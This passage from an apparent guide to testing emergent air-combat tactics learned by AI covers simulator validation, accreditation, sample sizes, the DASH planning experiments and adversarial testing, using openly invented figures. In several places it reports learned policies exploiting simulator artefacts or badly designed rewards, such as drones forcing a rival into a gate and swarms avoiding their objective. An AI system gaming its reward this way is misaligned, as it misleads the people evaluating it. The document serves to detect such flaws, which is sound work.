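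The nearest historical case involving weapon effects is Falco's gun, which did damage whenever the target was inside a cone 3,000 feet long. When two aircraft are flying nose to nose, a real shell takes roughly half a second to cover that distance, and a target turning at 5 g moves about 20 feet sideways in that time. A simulator without debris would also leave out the other danger of firing at close range, which is being hit by pieces of the target.

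Errors in the simulated opponent showed up in the 2025 drone races, when the competitively trained drones could only draw with an erratic rival. Three real races are weak evidence, but no change to the simulated physics would have prepared the drones for a rival that flew like that. A simulated opponent can also be too easy. *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020) describes five types of practice adversary, including a "zombie" that flew like a cruise missile or a large drone. A system that beats a zombie may still lose to a fighter.

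In the same drone races, the scoring gave a leading drone little reason not to force its rival into a gate, and this happened with real drones. A scoring error can therefore go undetected by every check on physics, so testers have to look for it by comparing the score with the commander's written outcome and limits.

### Tracing what the tactic needs

Testers can begin with the recordings they already have. One cheap check is whether the aircraft ever gains energy from nowhere. Its energy per unit of weight, which pilots measure in feet, is:

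E = h + v² / 2g

Here h is height, v is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In still air, only the engine can add to E, at a maximum rate of thrust times speed divided by weight. An aircraft whose thrust equals its weight gains at most 675 feet of E per second at 400 knots, even with no drag. If the log shows it gaining 900 feet in a second at that speed, the simulator has a bug. The check won't catch a drag figure that is only 10% too low, because the aircraft would still obey the laws of physics.

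The testers then list the assumptions on which the tactic depends, drawing on their description of it. The offset pass needs a good estimate of the opponent's position, enough turning performance to come round behind, and an opponent that doesn't turn into it too early. For Falco, the list would start with aim. ExecutiveGov reports that the commentator Justin Mock said the agent sometimes made the basic mistake of turning away from its enemy, then recovered through "superior aiming ability". Its aim depended on perfect position data and a forgiving gun, so those assumptions are the most worth changing.

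Some assumptions are things the simulator leaves out, such as debris or turbulence. These have no setting to change, so a team that lists only the available settings could easily miss the most important error. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which sets binding rules for simulations that supply official results in operational testing, requires the validation plan to describe missing parameters that could significantly affect those results.

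### Changing one assumption at a time

The next check is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the simulator's inputs and measuring how much the results change. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends making small changes to check whether the results respond reasonably. A small change should usually have a small and predictable effect.

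For the offset pass, the testers freeze the policy and worsen its information about the opponent. In the invented results, a delay of 0.2 seconds cuts the success rate from 70% to 68%, and a random position error of up to 100 feet cuts it from 70% to 69%. Together they cut it to 66%, a loss of four percentage points rather than the three expected from adding the separate losses, because the policy acts on a position that is both old and wrong. Changing one assumption at a time shows which one matters, but testers need a combined run to find an interaction like this.

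The testers also have to run the baseline tactic under the same conditions, since worse information will probably make any tactic less effective. The table adds a second invented tactic, which is an artefact of the simulator.

| | Original simulator | With delay and position error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offset pass** | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
| **Baseline tactic** | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
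| **Artefact** | 70% | 45% | −25 points |

The offset pass keeps 8 points of its 10-point advantage, so most of the advantage does not depend on perfect information. The artefact started with the same score but now does 13 points worse than the baseline. With 1,000 runs for each entry, the margin of error on the 8-point advantage is about 4 points, which is small enough to distinguish the advantage from zero but too large to show that it has shrunk from 10 points.

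Testers should base the delay on measurements of the real sensors, because they could make almost any tactic pass with a tiny delay or fail with a huge one. They can also increase the delay until the advantage disappears. If that happens at 0.7 seconds and the real delay is 0.2 seconds, the tactic can tolerate some extra delay. If it happens at 0.25 seconds, a slightly slower processor could remove the advantage.

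### A second simulator

To find a mistake in code that every run shares, testers need to fly the same frozen policy in a simulator that someone else built, because changing settings can't expose it. This adapts the differential testing in the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 by keeping the policy the same and changing the simulator.

The second simulator has to be independent of the first in the parts that affect the tactic. If both use the same table of drag figures, both will contain its errors, and if both use an opponent that flies straight on, the offset pass will work in both. Simulators from different companies can still share components, so testers should ask where each one got its flight data, sensor models and opponents.

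Disagreement between simulators is also hard to interpret at first, because the mistake may be in the connection between the policy and the new simulator. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems notes that platforms such as Unity and Unreal Engine handle rotation differently. A policy that receives an angle with the wrong sign will turn the wrong way and lose, even if its tactic is sound. Before running whole engagements, testers can feed both simulators the same fixed sequence of commands and compare the paths. If the paths differ in a simple level turn, testers can start by checking the connection.

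### Comparing the simulator with live data

Two simulators can agree and both be wrong, so testers eventually need measurements from real aircraft. DARPA's follow-on programme flew several teams' agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16, and the programme's manager said this provided "performance feedback under real flight conditions" (DARPA, 2023). A team can get useful data without flying the complete offset pass. It can measure how quickly the aircraft turns at the relevant speeds, how old its sensor data is, and how two crewed aircraft with a safe height difference appear to each other's sensors as they cross.

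The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.102 allows this piecemeal approach where live data is scarce, provided testers also check the connections between the pieces. The manual forbids validating a simulator with the data used to build or adjust it. If engineers set the simulated turn rate from last month's flights, the simulator will match those flights, so testers need data from new ones.

A few live engagements are a weak test of the whole simulator. Suppose it predicts a 70% success rate, the real rate is only 50%, and the testers run ten engagements. At the usual 5% threshold, they would conclude that the simulator overstates the success rate only if they won four or fewer. With a real rate of 50%, that happens 38% of the time, so they would usually miss the 20-point error. Finding "no significant difference" after ten engagements is poor evidence that the simulator is right. Continuous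 measurements, such as turn rate and sensor error, usually provide more information per engagement than a win or a loss does.

More simulated runs won't make up for missing flights. Manual 5000.102 distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, from constant errors, which stay the same however many samples they collect. A million runs would give a very precise estimate of how often the offset pass wins in the simulator, but a faulty gun model would bias every run in the same way.

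### What accreditation covers

The armed forces use a formal process of verification, validation and accreditation to decide whether to rely on a simulator. Verification checks that the software does what its designers intended, for example that it correctly solves their equation for a turn. Validation checks that the result matches the real world closely enough, for example by comparing the simulated turn with a real one. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) governs the process, and the service's operational test agency decides on accreditation for operational testing.

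The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook recommends nine steps from a handbook by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The team states the intended use, chooses the measures, identifies the factors that affect them, sets the acceptable error and estimates how much data it needs. It then alternates between modelling and testing until the simulator is good enough, verifies the final version, compares it with real data, and decides whether it is acceptable for the intended use.

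The team defines the simulator's intended use first, so validation may not cover tactics that emerge later. Suppose the team planned for the baseline tactic, in which the aircraft approaches from behind, closes at up to 300 knots and stays at least 1,500 feet away. Engineers validated the simulator in those conditions, and the agency accredited it. The emergent tactic, the offset pass, closes at 1,000 knots and comes within 600 feet. The simulated airflow, sensors and opponent may all be accurate in these conditions too, but the engineers haven't checked because they didn't know the aircraft would fly this way.

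Under paragraph 3.5.c of Department of Defense Manual 5000.102, the agency can't accredit a simulator until the team has verified and validated it for the intended evaluation in the relevant region of the operational envelope, the range of conditions in which the system works. The same simulator can be valid for one tactic but not another. Testers can apply this rule by comparing the speeds, distances and angles in the logs with those in the validation data. For the offset pass, they should look mainly at the few seconds around the crossing, because a long, ordinary approach could make most of the log resemble the validation data even if the crossing doesn't.

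Some service rules are looser. Army rules, for example, allow an official to accredit a simulator for a whole class of uses, and a new use within that class may not need full validation. For testing, however, the guidebook requires accreditation for the specific use, even if the simulator is general-purpose. A team therefore can't rely on accreditation for air combat in general to cover the offset pass, but it can reuse earlier documents and concentrate on what has changed.

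If live data for the crossing is unavailable, the manual allows other evidence, including sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed simulator and expert review. Engineers can sometimes use physical laws to extrapolate from existing data. For example, estimating a turning radius at 500 knots from measurements at 400 knots is safer than guessing how an enemy pilot will react. Under the manual, missing data may prevent accreditation altogether.

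Unlike Manual 5000.101, Manual 5000.102 does not exclude reinforcement learning. But it covers simulations that supply official test results in place of live data, so the simulator in which the aircraft learned its tactics may never have gone through the manual's process. That is tolerable if testers produce their results in a separate, accredited simulator. If they use the training simulator for both purposes, the test will contain the same errors that helped to produce the tactic.

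### Training across varied settings

Developers can make artefacts less likely by changing the simulator during training, a method called domain randomisation. Each engagement uses different settings, such as another sensor delay, air density or engine response. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result:

maximise E over ξ of E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | ξ ]

Here ξ stands for the settings drawn for one engagement, and the rest of the formula is the same expected reward as before. In section 5.4.4 of its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends an automated version of this method for testing as well as training. Software varies both the surroundings, such as weather and terrain, and the system itself, such as sensor noise and limits on its controls.

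If half the training engagements include the delay and position error, the invented artefact wins 57.5% on average and the baseline wins 59%, so a policy rewarded only for wins should learn the baseline. If only a fifth include them, the artefact wins 65% and the baseline 59.6%. The artefact stays ahead as long as more than about 57% of the engagements are fault-free, so adding some variation is not enough by itself to remove it.

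A policy with memory might infer the simulator's settings, for instance from how late the opponent seems to respond, and use the artefact only in the fault-free engagements. In a real aircraft it would then fall back on the baseline. That is safe enough, but the policy's average training score would overstate how well it can perform there.

Randomisation works best against errors in values that developers know are uncertain. It does not correct an error present in every version of the simulator. If no version includes debris, the aircraft will not learn to avoid it, however much the other settings vary. Opponents with different engines may all still fly straight through the pass, and varying the weather does not correct a wrong score. The guidebook notes that choosing realistic ranges requires expert knowledge and can introduce its own bias. Ranges that are too wide may also produce a cautious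 policy that suits no real aircraft particularly well.

Testers should find out which settings the developers randomised in training, and over what ranges. Repeating those variations would mostly confirm that training had worked. A better test includes some combinations of settings, and at least one kind of fault, that were absent from training.

### When the simulator is too crude

A good tactic can fail these checks because the simulator is bad. At a closing speed of 1,000 knots, two aircraft move about 170 feet closer together every tenth of a second. A simulator that updates ten times a second could miss the best moment to fire or miscalculate the distance at the crossing. If the simulated opponent also has perfect information, a manoeuvre that would confuse a real pilot will not confuse it. The offset pass might therefore lose in such a simulator but work in real flight.

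A failed check removes the evidence for a tactic but doesn't prove that the tactic is useless. The next step depends on why the check failed. If the invented artefact falls to 45% with a delay that matches the real sensors, the current policy is unfit for use, even if the idea behind it is clever. If the fall comes from a delay three times as long as the real one, the test was too harsh and the testers should repeat it with a realistic delay.

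The developers can also retrain the policy with the realistic delay. If the new policy uses the same manoeuvre and it beats the baseline, the idea was sound and the first policy had only tuned it to perfect information. If the new policy doesn't use the manoeuvre, that counts against it, although another training run might still find a version that works.

A team could excuse every bad result by blaming the simulator. Anyone who raises that objection should therefore name the specific defect and, before the rerun, write down how they expect the success rate to change once engineers fix it. In the meantime, the aircraft can keep flying the baseline tactic, which is already approved, so waiting loses only the advantage the new tactic might have brought.

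## Measuring whether the tactic works better than the current one

Even if the offset pass doesn't depend on a simulator flaw, the armed forces need to know whether it beats the baseline tactic, and by how much. Testers can find out by comparing the two tactics with everything else kept the same. As before, all figures for the offset pass are invented.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Comparing win rates with and without the offset pass in the existing logs could mislead the testers, because the policy determines when the aircraft flies it. Suppose the aircraft flies the pass mainly when a fight starts nose to nose, and any competent tactic wins 70% of such fights and 60% of the rest. The logs would then show an advantage of up to ten percentage points for the pass, even if it adds nothing.

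Testers can avoid this by randomly assigning each engagement, before it starts, to software with the new policy or software that flies the baseline tactic. They count the result for the assigned version even if the new policy ends up flying something else. Both versions get the same mission, aircraft, weapons and opponents, and their starting positions come from the same reserved scenarios. Testers should also decide in advance to use only head-on starts, because most engagements in a broader mix wouldn't include the pass, and a ten-point advantage could shrink to about one point.

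Random assignment matters even more when people fly the opposing aircraft. If a squadron faces the baseline tactic in the morning and the offset pass in the afternoon, its pilots will be more tired but also better practised when they meet the new tactic. Mixing the two tactics at random within each session, so that every pilot meets both, keeps these effects from favouring either one. The testers shouldn't tell the pilots which version is coming. Some will work it out anyway, and the testers should run a separate test against opponents who have learned to counter the pass.

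### Choosing what to measure

A tactic can win more often than the current one and still be worse overall, so testers need to measure friendly losses and resources used as well as what the tactic achieves.

| Measure | Offset pass | Baseline tactic |
|---|---|---|
| **Mission outcome:** the aircraft shoots down its opponent and survives | 70% | 60% |
| **Own losses:** the opponent shoots down the aircraft | 20% | 30% |
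| **Side effects:** a friendly aircraft nearby has to change course | 8% | 3% |
| **Operator workload:** the supervising pilot's rating of effort, from 0 to 100 | 55 | 40 |

Aircraft flying the offset pass shoot down 3.5 opponents for every aircraft lost, compared with 2 for the baseline. But the pass disturbs friendly aircraft more often and is harder to supervise. A pilot who can supervise four aircraft flying the baseline might manage only three flying the pass, and having one fewer aircraft in the fight could outweigh the advantage in each duel.

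Before the test, the commander's staff should decide which measure will determine whether the new tactic is better and how much worse the others may get. If testers check four unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 19%. A team that picks its main measure after the test can choose whichever one most favours its tactic.

### How many runs it takes

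Wins vary by chance, so the testers need enough runs to tell a real advantage from luck. A standard formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of runs for each tactic:

n = ( z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.70 and 0.60, and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. With these numbers:

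n = (1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.671)² / 0.10² ≈ 356

The testers therefore need about 356 runs of each tactic, or 712 in total.

With only 20 runs each, the offset pass would be expected to win 14 and the baseline 12. The test would detect the real advantage only about one time in ten, and about one time in five the offset pass would win fewer runs than the baseline. If the baseline won 12, the offset pass would have to win 18 for the difference to be statistically significant. That would be a gap of 30 percentage points, three times the true one, so even a significant result would give the commander an inflated figure.

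Smaller advantages take many more runs to detect. With realistic sensor delay and position error, the pass won 66% of runs in simulation and the baseline won 58%. Detecting that eight-point gap takes about 577 runs of each tactic, while telling 65% from 60% takes about 1,471 of each. The testers should base the number of runs on the smallest advantage that would justify changing the tactic, because the advantage they hope for may be larger than the real one.

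In a simulator, testers can save runs by flying both versions from each starting position against the same opponent. Suppose that out of every 100 positions, both tactics win from 50, only the offset pass wins from 20, only the baseline wins from 10, and neither wins from the other 20. The offset pass still wins 70% of the time and the baseline 60%, but only the 30 positions with different results help show which tactic is better. About 234 positions are then enough, or 468 runs instead of 712.

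The formula assumes the runs are independent. Several hundred engagements against the same four pilots would show a lot about how the tactic does against those four, but much less about pilots in general. In that case, adding pilots is more useful than adding engagements with the same ones.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends sequential testing, in which each round of tests builds on the results so far. This can reduce the number of flights needed, but testers have to set the rule for stopping before they start. If they check the results at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the difference looks significant at the 5% level, the chance of finding a difference where none exists rises to about 14%. They can allow for this by setting a stricter threshold at each check.

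### Billions of possible conditions

The 712 runs cover only a tiny part of what the aircraft might meet. Section 4.2.12 of the guidebook lists factors such as weather, terrain, civilian traffic, enemy actions and the number of friendly units nearby, and estimates that they could easily produce billions to trillions of combinations. Ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, and simulating each one once would take more than 300 years at one engagement per second.

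In the guidebook, "coverage" means the range of conditions under which testers understand the system. Repeating one scenario many times shows how much the results vary in that scenario, but adds no coverage. Software engineers also measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during a test. Code coverage is a poor guide here because a neural network may run the same code in every engagement while the aircraft behaves differently from one engagement to the next.

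Testers can estimate a tactic's average success rate without trying every combination of conditions. If they draw conditions at random, at the rates they expect in service, they can estimate a 70% success rate to within about five percentage points from 356 runs, even with trillions of possible combinations. But the average could hide a rare condition in which the tactic always fails. Three other ways of choosing runs provide different information.

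A designed experiment varies several factors at once in a planned pattern. Five factors at two settings each, such as high and low closing speed, give 32 combinations. Flying each tactic 12 times in every combination takes 384 runs per tactic, which is enough for the main comparison. The same runs also show how each factor affects one tactic's advantage over the other, but less precisely. Detecting a ten-point change in the advantage between fast and slow closings takes about four times as many runs as detecting a ten-point advantage overall.

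Analysts usually assume that results change smoothly between the tested points, which may be wrong for a learned policy. An aircraft that switches tactics when its opponent's nose points within 20 degrees of it could behave very differently at 19 and 21 degrees. Porter and colleagues argue that testers cannot make inferences about untested scenarios when the system is a black box. That claim is too strong for an average estimated from a random sample, which requires no model of the system, but it is sound for any particular untested condition.

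Combinatorial testing ensures that every pair of settings, or every group of three, appears in at least one run. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen runs include every pair and thirteen include every group of three. This works well for finding faults that occur whenever certain settings are combined, such as software that crashes when the radio link fails in heavy rain. It is much less useful for measuring win rates, because one lost fight in rain with a failed link could easily be bad luck.

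In an adaptive search, software uses earlier results to choose the next test conditions, concentrating on those where the aircraft does badly or its behaviour changes abruptly. The guidebook lists the Range Adversarial Planning Tool among its resources for this. An adaptive search can find weaknesses that a random sample of the same size would probably miss, but it can't measure how common they are. If the aircraft loses 40 of 100 runs that the search chose because they looked dangerous, its loss rate in service could be 20%.

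| Method | How testers choose runs | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Random sample** | They draw conditions at the rates expected in service. | The tactic has this average success rate, within a stated margin of error. |
| **Designed experiment** | They vary a few factors in a planned pattern. | These factors change the advantage by this much within the tested ranges. |
| **Combinatorial testing** | They include every pair or group of three settings. | No fault appeared in runs that together included every such pair or group. |
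| **Adaptive search** | Software uses earlier results to choose the next run. | The tactic fails in these particular conditions. |

For the offset pass, it makes sense to start with an adaptive search, while the developers can still fix the problems it finds. The software should then be frozen before the randomised comparison, because the result applies only to the version tested. Rare breaches of a safety limit need a separate calculation.

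### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared battle plans made by software with those made by human staff in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The software proposes courses of action, which are options for carrying out a mission. A single option isn't an emergent tactic unless the software produces it repeatedly, but the experiments involve the same problem of comparing a new method with an established one.

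Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes DASH-1, a 2025 experiment in Las Vegas in which a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario without AI, then used AI in a similar but not identical one. The Air Force reported that with AI the staff made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, with machine errors "on par with human error". But some of the improvement may have come from practice in the first round or from an easier second scenario. The Air Force could have separated these effects from the effect of the software by having half the staff use the AI first and using each scenario equally often with and without it.

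In DASH-2, development teams had two weeks to build tools that matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that, according to Major General Robert Claude, the AI tools produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. The tools therefore produced about 400 times as many plans per minute. Claude added that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor in certain weather. A planner in a hurry could easily miss such errors, and checking the plans reduces the speed advantage.

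The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, sounds more positive. It says the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That improvement is a projection, which is weaker evidence than a second test would have been. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, someone still has to find the 1,800 invalid ones.

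Claude's remarks and the official account may both be right, because human plans can be invalid too. The results of DASH-3, which the Air Force published in January 2026, suggest that they often are. Six companies and a team from the Air Force's battle lab brought tools, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the machines generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

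The Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither its account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* names the judges or gives their rule for deciding whether a plan was valid. Neither specifies how many plans the judges assessed or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. A plan might fail because it would run out of fuel or because a judge disliked the route, so interpreting the 48% requires knowing why plans failed.

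The 97% figure is also for the best tool, while the 48% covers the human results generally. When the best tool is picked after the scores are known, its score tends to overstate its true rate. If seven tools all had a true rate of 70% and judges assessed 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 84% by luck. Such luck is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap, but the best tool would probably score lower in a repeat test.

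Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under pressure by giving them one hour to solve unfamiliar problems. Most had trained mainly in air operations, and one relatively junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. They also had to work with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. Humans and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written parts for its software. The tool's score therefore reflects both the software and that preparation, and human planners might also have done better with a cleaned-up briefing.

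DASH-3 is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can quickly produce acceptable options under those conditions, but weaker evidence that it would outperform experienced staff doing familiar work with their usual data. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The judges assessed the plans on their own merits, so the 97% isn't a measured rate of mission success.

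Henley (2026) describes a later two-week experiment in the series, in which a Space Force member led a mixed crew working with Air Force battle managers and software developers. In comparisons like these, the organisers would ideally write the rule for a valid plan beforehand, remove any sign of who made each plan, and have at least two judges rate each one independently.

### Rating generated opponents in the Netherlands

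Toubman (2020) took more of these precautions in *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University. He asked whether software could generate the behaviour of enemy aircraft in pilot training, and compared four sets of behaviour written by professionals with four generated by a learning algorithm. Each set controlled a group of four simulated aircraft.

The algorithm selected rules from a collection and gave more weight to those that helped the simulated aircraft win. It could only recombine existing rules, so Toubman built the collection himself, taking rules from the professionals' work and adding variations, such as a turn in the opposite direction. The simulated aircraft trained for 40 engagements against each of two enemy formations. In early trials, some kept switching between attacking one opponent and evading another. Toubman notes that this could be quite effective in automated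 simulations, but he rejected it as too unlike human behaviour for training. He therefore changed the format of the generated rules so that only one state, such as attack or defence, could be active at a time.

Teams of four Dutch F-16 pilots then fought the simulated aircraft. They faced the eight sets of behaviour in random order and didn't know which ones the algorithm had generated. Five qualified weapons instructors watched recordings of the fights and rated the behaviour on nine items, each on a five-point scale. The items included whether the simulated aircraft forced the pilots to change their plan, flew realistically, and tested the pilots' skills.

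Toubman wanted to show that the generated behaviour was as good as the professionals', and an ordinary significance test can't do that. It only measures evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. If the result isn't significant, the two may be equal, or there may have been too few runs to detect a difference. Suppose the offset pass won 14 of its 20 runs and the baseline won 12 of its 20. The difference wouldn't be significant, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 19 points in the baseline's favour to 39 points in the pass's favour, so it would be wrong to conclude that the tactics were equal.

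An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The researchers first choose a margin, δ, the smallest difference that would matter. They then test two claims about the average ratings μ₁ and μ₂:

μ₁ − μ₂ ≤ −δ and μ₁ − μ₂ ≥ δ

To test whether the new tactic and the current one are equivalent, testers choose a margin, δ, and try to reject both the claim that the new tactic is worse by at least δ and the claim that it is better by at least δ. If the data allow them to reject both, the difference is probably smaller than δ, and they can call the two tactics equivalent. At the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to fall between −δ and δ.

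The generated and professional behaviour received equivalent ratings on six of the nine items and different ratings on two. The generated aircraft were rated as coming within a tactically relevant range more often (an average score of 3.92 against 3.18) and as reacting more often to the area that the pilots' missiles could reach (3.33 against 2.75). Toubman regards both differences as signs that the generated aircraft were more challenging opponents.

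The remaining item was about whether the pilots could fire without being under threat. The average ratings didn't differ significantly, with a gap of 0.45 points. But the 90% confidence interval for the gap ran from 0.03 to 0.87 points, beyond the equivalence margin of 0.80, so equivalence wasn't shown either. Someone who ran only the ordinary significance test could have reported "no difference" for this item, but the data were inconclusive.

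The equivalence margins are the weakest part of the study. They ranged from 0.59 to 1.00 points, and a full point on most items is the difference between "sometimes" and "often". Toubman had no regulator or earlier study to set a margin, so he calculated each one from the number of ratings and how much they varied. More varied ratings therefore allowed a larger difference to count as equivalent. A better method would be to ask instructors beforehand how large a difference would affect training.

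Only five assessors rated the recordings. Their ratings agreed moderately well, but Toubman had checked the questionnaire only informally. The tests also treated several ratings of the same recording as separate evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Toubman's conclusion that the generated behaviour is "to a moderate extent" valid for training seems about right. The study measured how suitable the behaviour looked for training, and gives no reason to think that it would work better in combat.

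Equivalence testing is useful when testers want to claim that a change does no harm, such as when they want to show that a software update has left the offset pass's 60% success rate unchanged to within five points either way. With 80% power, that takes about 1,650 runs of each version if the true rates are equal. If they only need to show that the new version isn't more than five points worse, they can use a one-sided test, which takes fewer runs.

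### Is human performance the right standard?

Section 5.6.1 of the Department of Defense guidebook recommends judging autonomous systems against the human performance standards that the armed forces already use to train and assess operators. A system should do at least as well as a competent person at the same task. For the invented aircraft, this could mean flying the exercises that a fighter pilot has to pass before joining a squadron.

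Testers can judge an autonomous system by the standards already used for human crews. Commanders know what these standards mean, and instructors have experience applying them. The standards also give testers something to measure when the system's specification is vague. A human crew is often the real alternative, so an aircraft that makes some mistakes may still be the better choice if crews make more.

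The guidebook acknowledges that a relevant standard may not exist, that some standards depend on expert judgement, and that standards may not fit new capabilities. A grading sheet that rewards pilots for approaching from behind would penalise the offset pass even when it wins. Human standards can also set too low a bar. In DASH-3, a tool would have beaten the human planners even if 40% of its plans were invalid.

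Matching the average pilot may not be good enough. Unlike pilots, aircraft with the same policy all share the same weaknesses, so an enemy who finds one can use it against all of them. Porter and colleagues expect the public, the law and military users to hold autonomous systems to a higher standard than people.

Comparing an uncrewed aircraft with human crews doesn't isolate the effect of the tactic. If an uncrewed aircraft flying the offset pass beats a crew flying the baseline, the cause might be the tactic, faster reactions or the aircraft itself. To judge the tactic, testers should have the same uncrewed aircraft fly both. The comparison with a crew is the right one for deciding whether to send that aircraft in place of a crew. Where good human standards exist, they make a sensible minimum, but they shouldn't replace the baseline comparison or loosen the limits the commander set before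 testing.

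## Testing the tactic against an opponent that adapts

In the invented example, the offset pass succeeds 70% of the time against opponents that have never prepared for it. An enemy who kept losing aircraft to the pass would study recordings, work out what was happening and try something else. To find out how much of the ten-point advantage would remain, testers need adaptive opponents, which change their behaviour after seeing the tactic.

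### Why a fixed set of opponents can mislead

Tactics can beat one another in a cycle. Suppose the offset pass beats pilots who fly straight through the crossing, but loses to pilots who turn into it early. Turning early slows them down, so they lose to pilots who fly straight. A test against only pilots who fly straight would give the pass a high score, however many runs it included.

Adding more fixed opponents helps less than it seems to. Ataraxos, a program that plays the board game Stratego, won nearly every game against a standard benchmark of five bots, but *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) treats that benchmark as "meaningful only as a sanity check".

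Self-play produces tougher opponents, but only those that arise during training. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a policy that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops well short of that. Both sides also learn from the same games, so if neither copy of the aircraft ever turns early into the pass, neither learns how to counter that turn.

### Best responses and exploitability

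A best response is the opponent that does as well as possible against one particular policy. Let u(π, ρ) be the probability that policy π succeeds against opponent ρ. The best response to π is whichever ρ makes that probability lowest. Exploitability measures how much the opponent gains by finding it:

exploitability(π) = v − min over ρ of u(π, ρ)

Here v is the value of the game, the highest success rate any policy can guarantee against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to paper, so the exploitability of "always rock" is 1. Choosing at random has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can gain by studying it.

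Nobody can calculate v or the true best response for air combat. Testers can only train opponents and measure how far the tactic's success rate falls, and a stronger opponent might lower it further. Some researchers report how often the trained opponent wins. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports win rates of 96% and 91% for the two sides of a two-player game whose players had trained independently.

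### Freeze, attack, repair, repeat

Testers can search for a best response in rounds.

1. **Freeze the policy.** It must not change during the test, as in the comparison with the baseline.
2. **Train or recruit opponents to beat it.** Human pilots need recordings of the tactic and time to practise against it.
3. **Measure the drop.** Testers run the strongest opponents again on reserved scenarios, to allow for luck.
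4. **Repair the policy.** Developers retrain it against the new opponents, mixed with ordinary ones so that it doesn't forget how to beat those.
5. **Repeat with new opponents.** They should have played no part in the repair.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar loop in which AI coding agents write attack and defence programs for simulated robots. Each side can study the opponent's last tested program but not the one the opponent is currently writing. A test team could similarly hide opponents that are still in training, so that developers don't tune a repair to them.

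A policy can look safe only because the opponent used to test it was weak. In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) froze policies for a simulated drone swarm and trained enemy interceptors against each one. At first, the policy trained by self-play seemed about ten times harder to exploit than one trained against a scripted enemy. But both swarms had learned to stay away from their objective because the reward was badly designed, so the comparison showed little about how either would fight. After Jiang corrected the reward, the advantage disappeared. Jiang acknowledges that the interceptors may have trained too briefly to reveal a difference.

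Testers can check their attackers by planting a flaw in a copy of the policy, such as always turning left after the pass. If the attackers don't find it, their failure to beat the real policy is weak evidence that the policy is sound. Testers should also check how an attacker wins, because it may be exploiting a simulator artefact instead of a weakness in the tactic.

Training an attacker takes a lot of compute, so testers can start with a search that takes less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that finds situations where an agent does badly and doesn't require training an opponent. It could find starting positions from which the offset pass works poorly, but it might miss a new way to counter the pass that a patient enemy could discover.

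### When to keep the offset pass

Suppose the aircraft's 500-foot limit makes it turn away whenever another aircraft comes close, and the trained opponents discover this. They turn into the pass early, force the aircraft wide and get behind it. The success rate of the offset pass falls from 70% to 40%. Other opponents put the same effort into beating the baseline tactic, and its success rate falls from 60% to 55%. These figures are invented, but a smaller fall for the baseline is plausible, since crews have had years to find and fix its weaknesses.

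The better tactic now depends on how many opponents are unprepared. If p is their share, and the rest have prepared for whichever tactic they meet, the two tactics are equal when:

70p + 40(1 − p) = 60p + 55(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.6, or 60%, where both tactics succeed 58% of the time.

| Share of opponents unprepared | Offset pass | Baseline tactic |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 70% | 60% |
| **80%** | 64% | 59% |
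| **60%** | 58% | 58% |
| **40%** | 52% | 57% |
| **0%** | 40% | 55% |

A commander could therefore keep the pass for an important raid early in a war, before any opponent has seen it. The pass gains 10 percentage points over the baseline in each engagement with an unprepared opponent and loses 15 in each engagement with a prepared one, so two engagements with a prepared opponent cancel the gain from three with an unprepared one. The staff need a way to notice when the enemy has learned to counter the pass.

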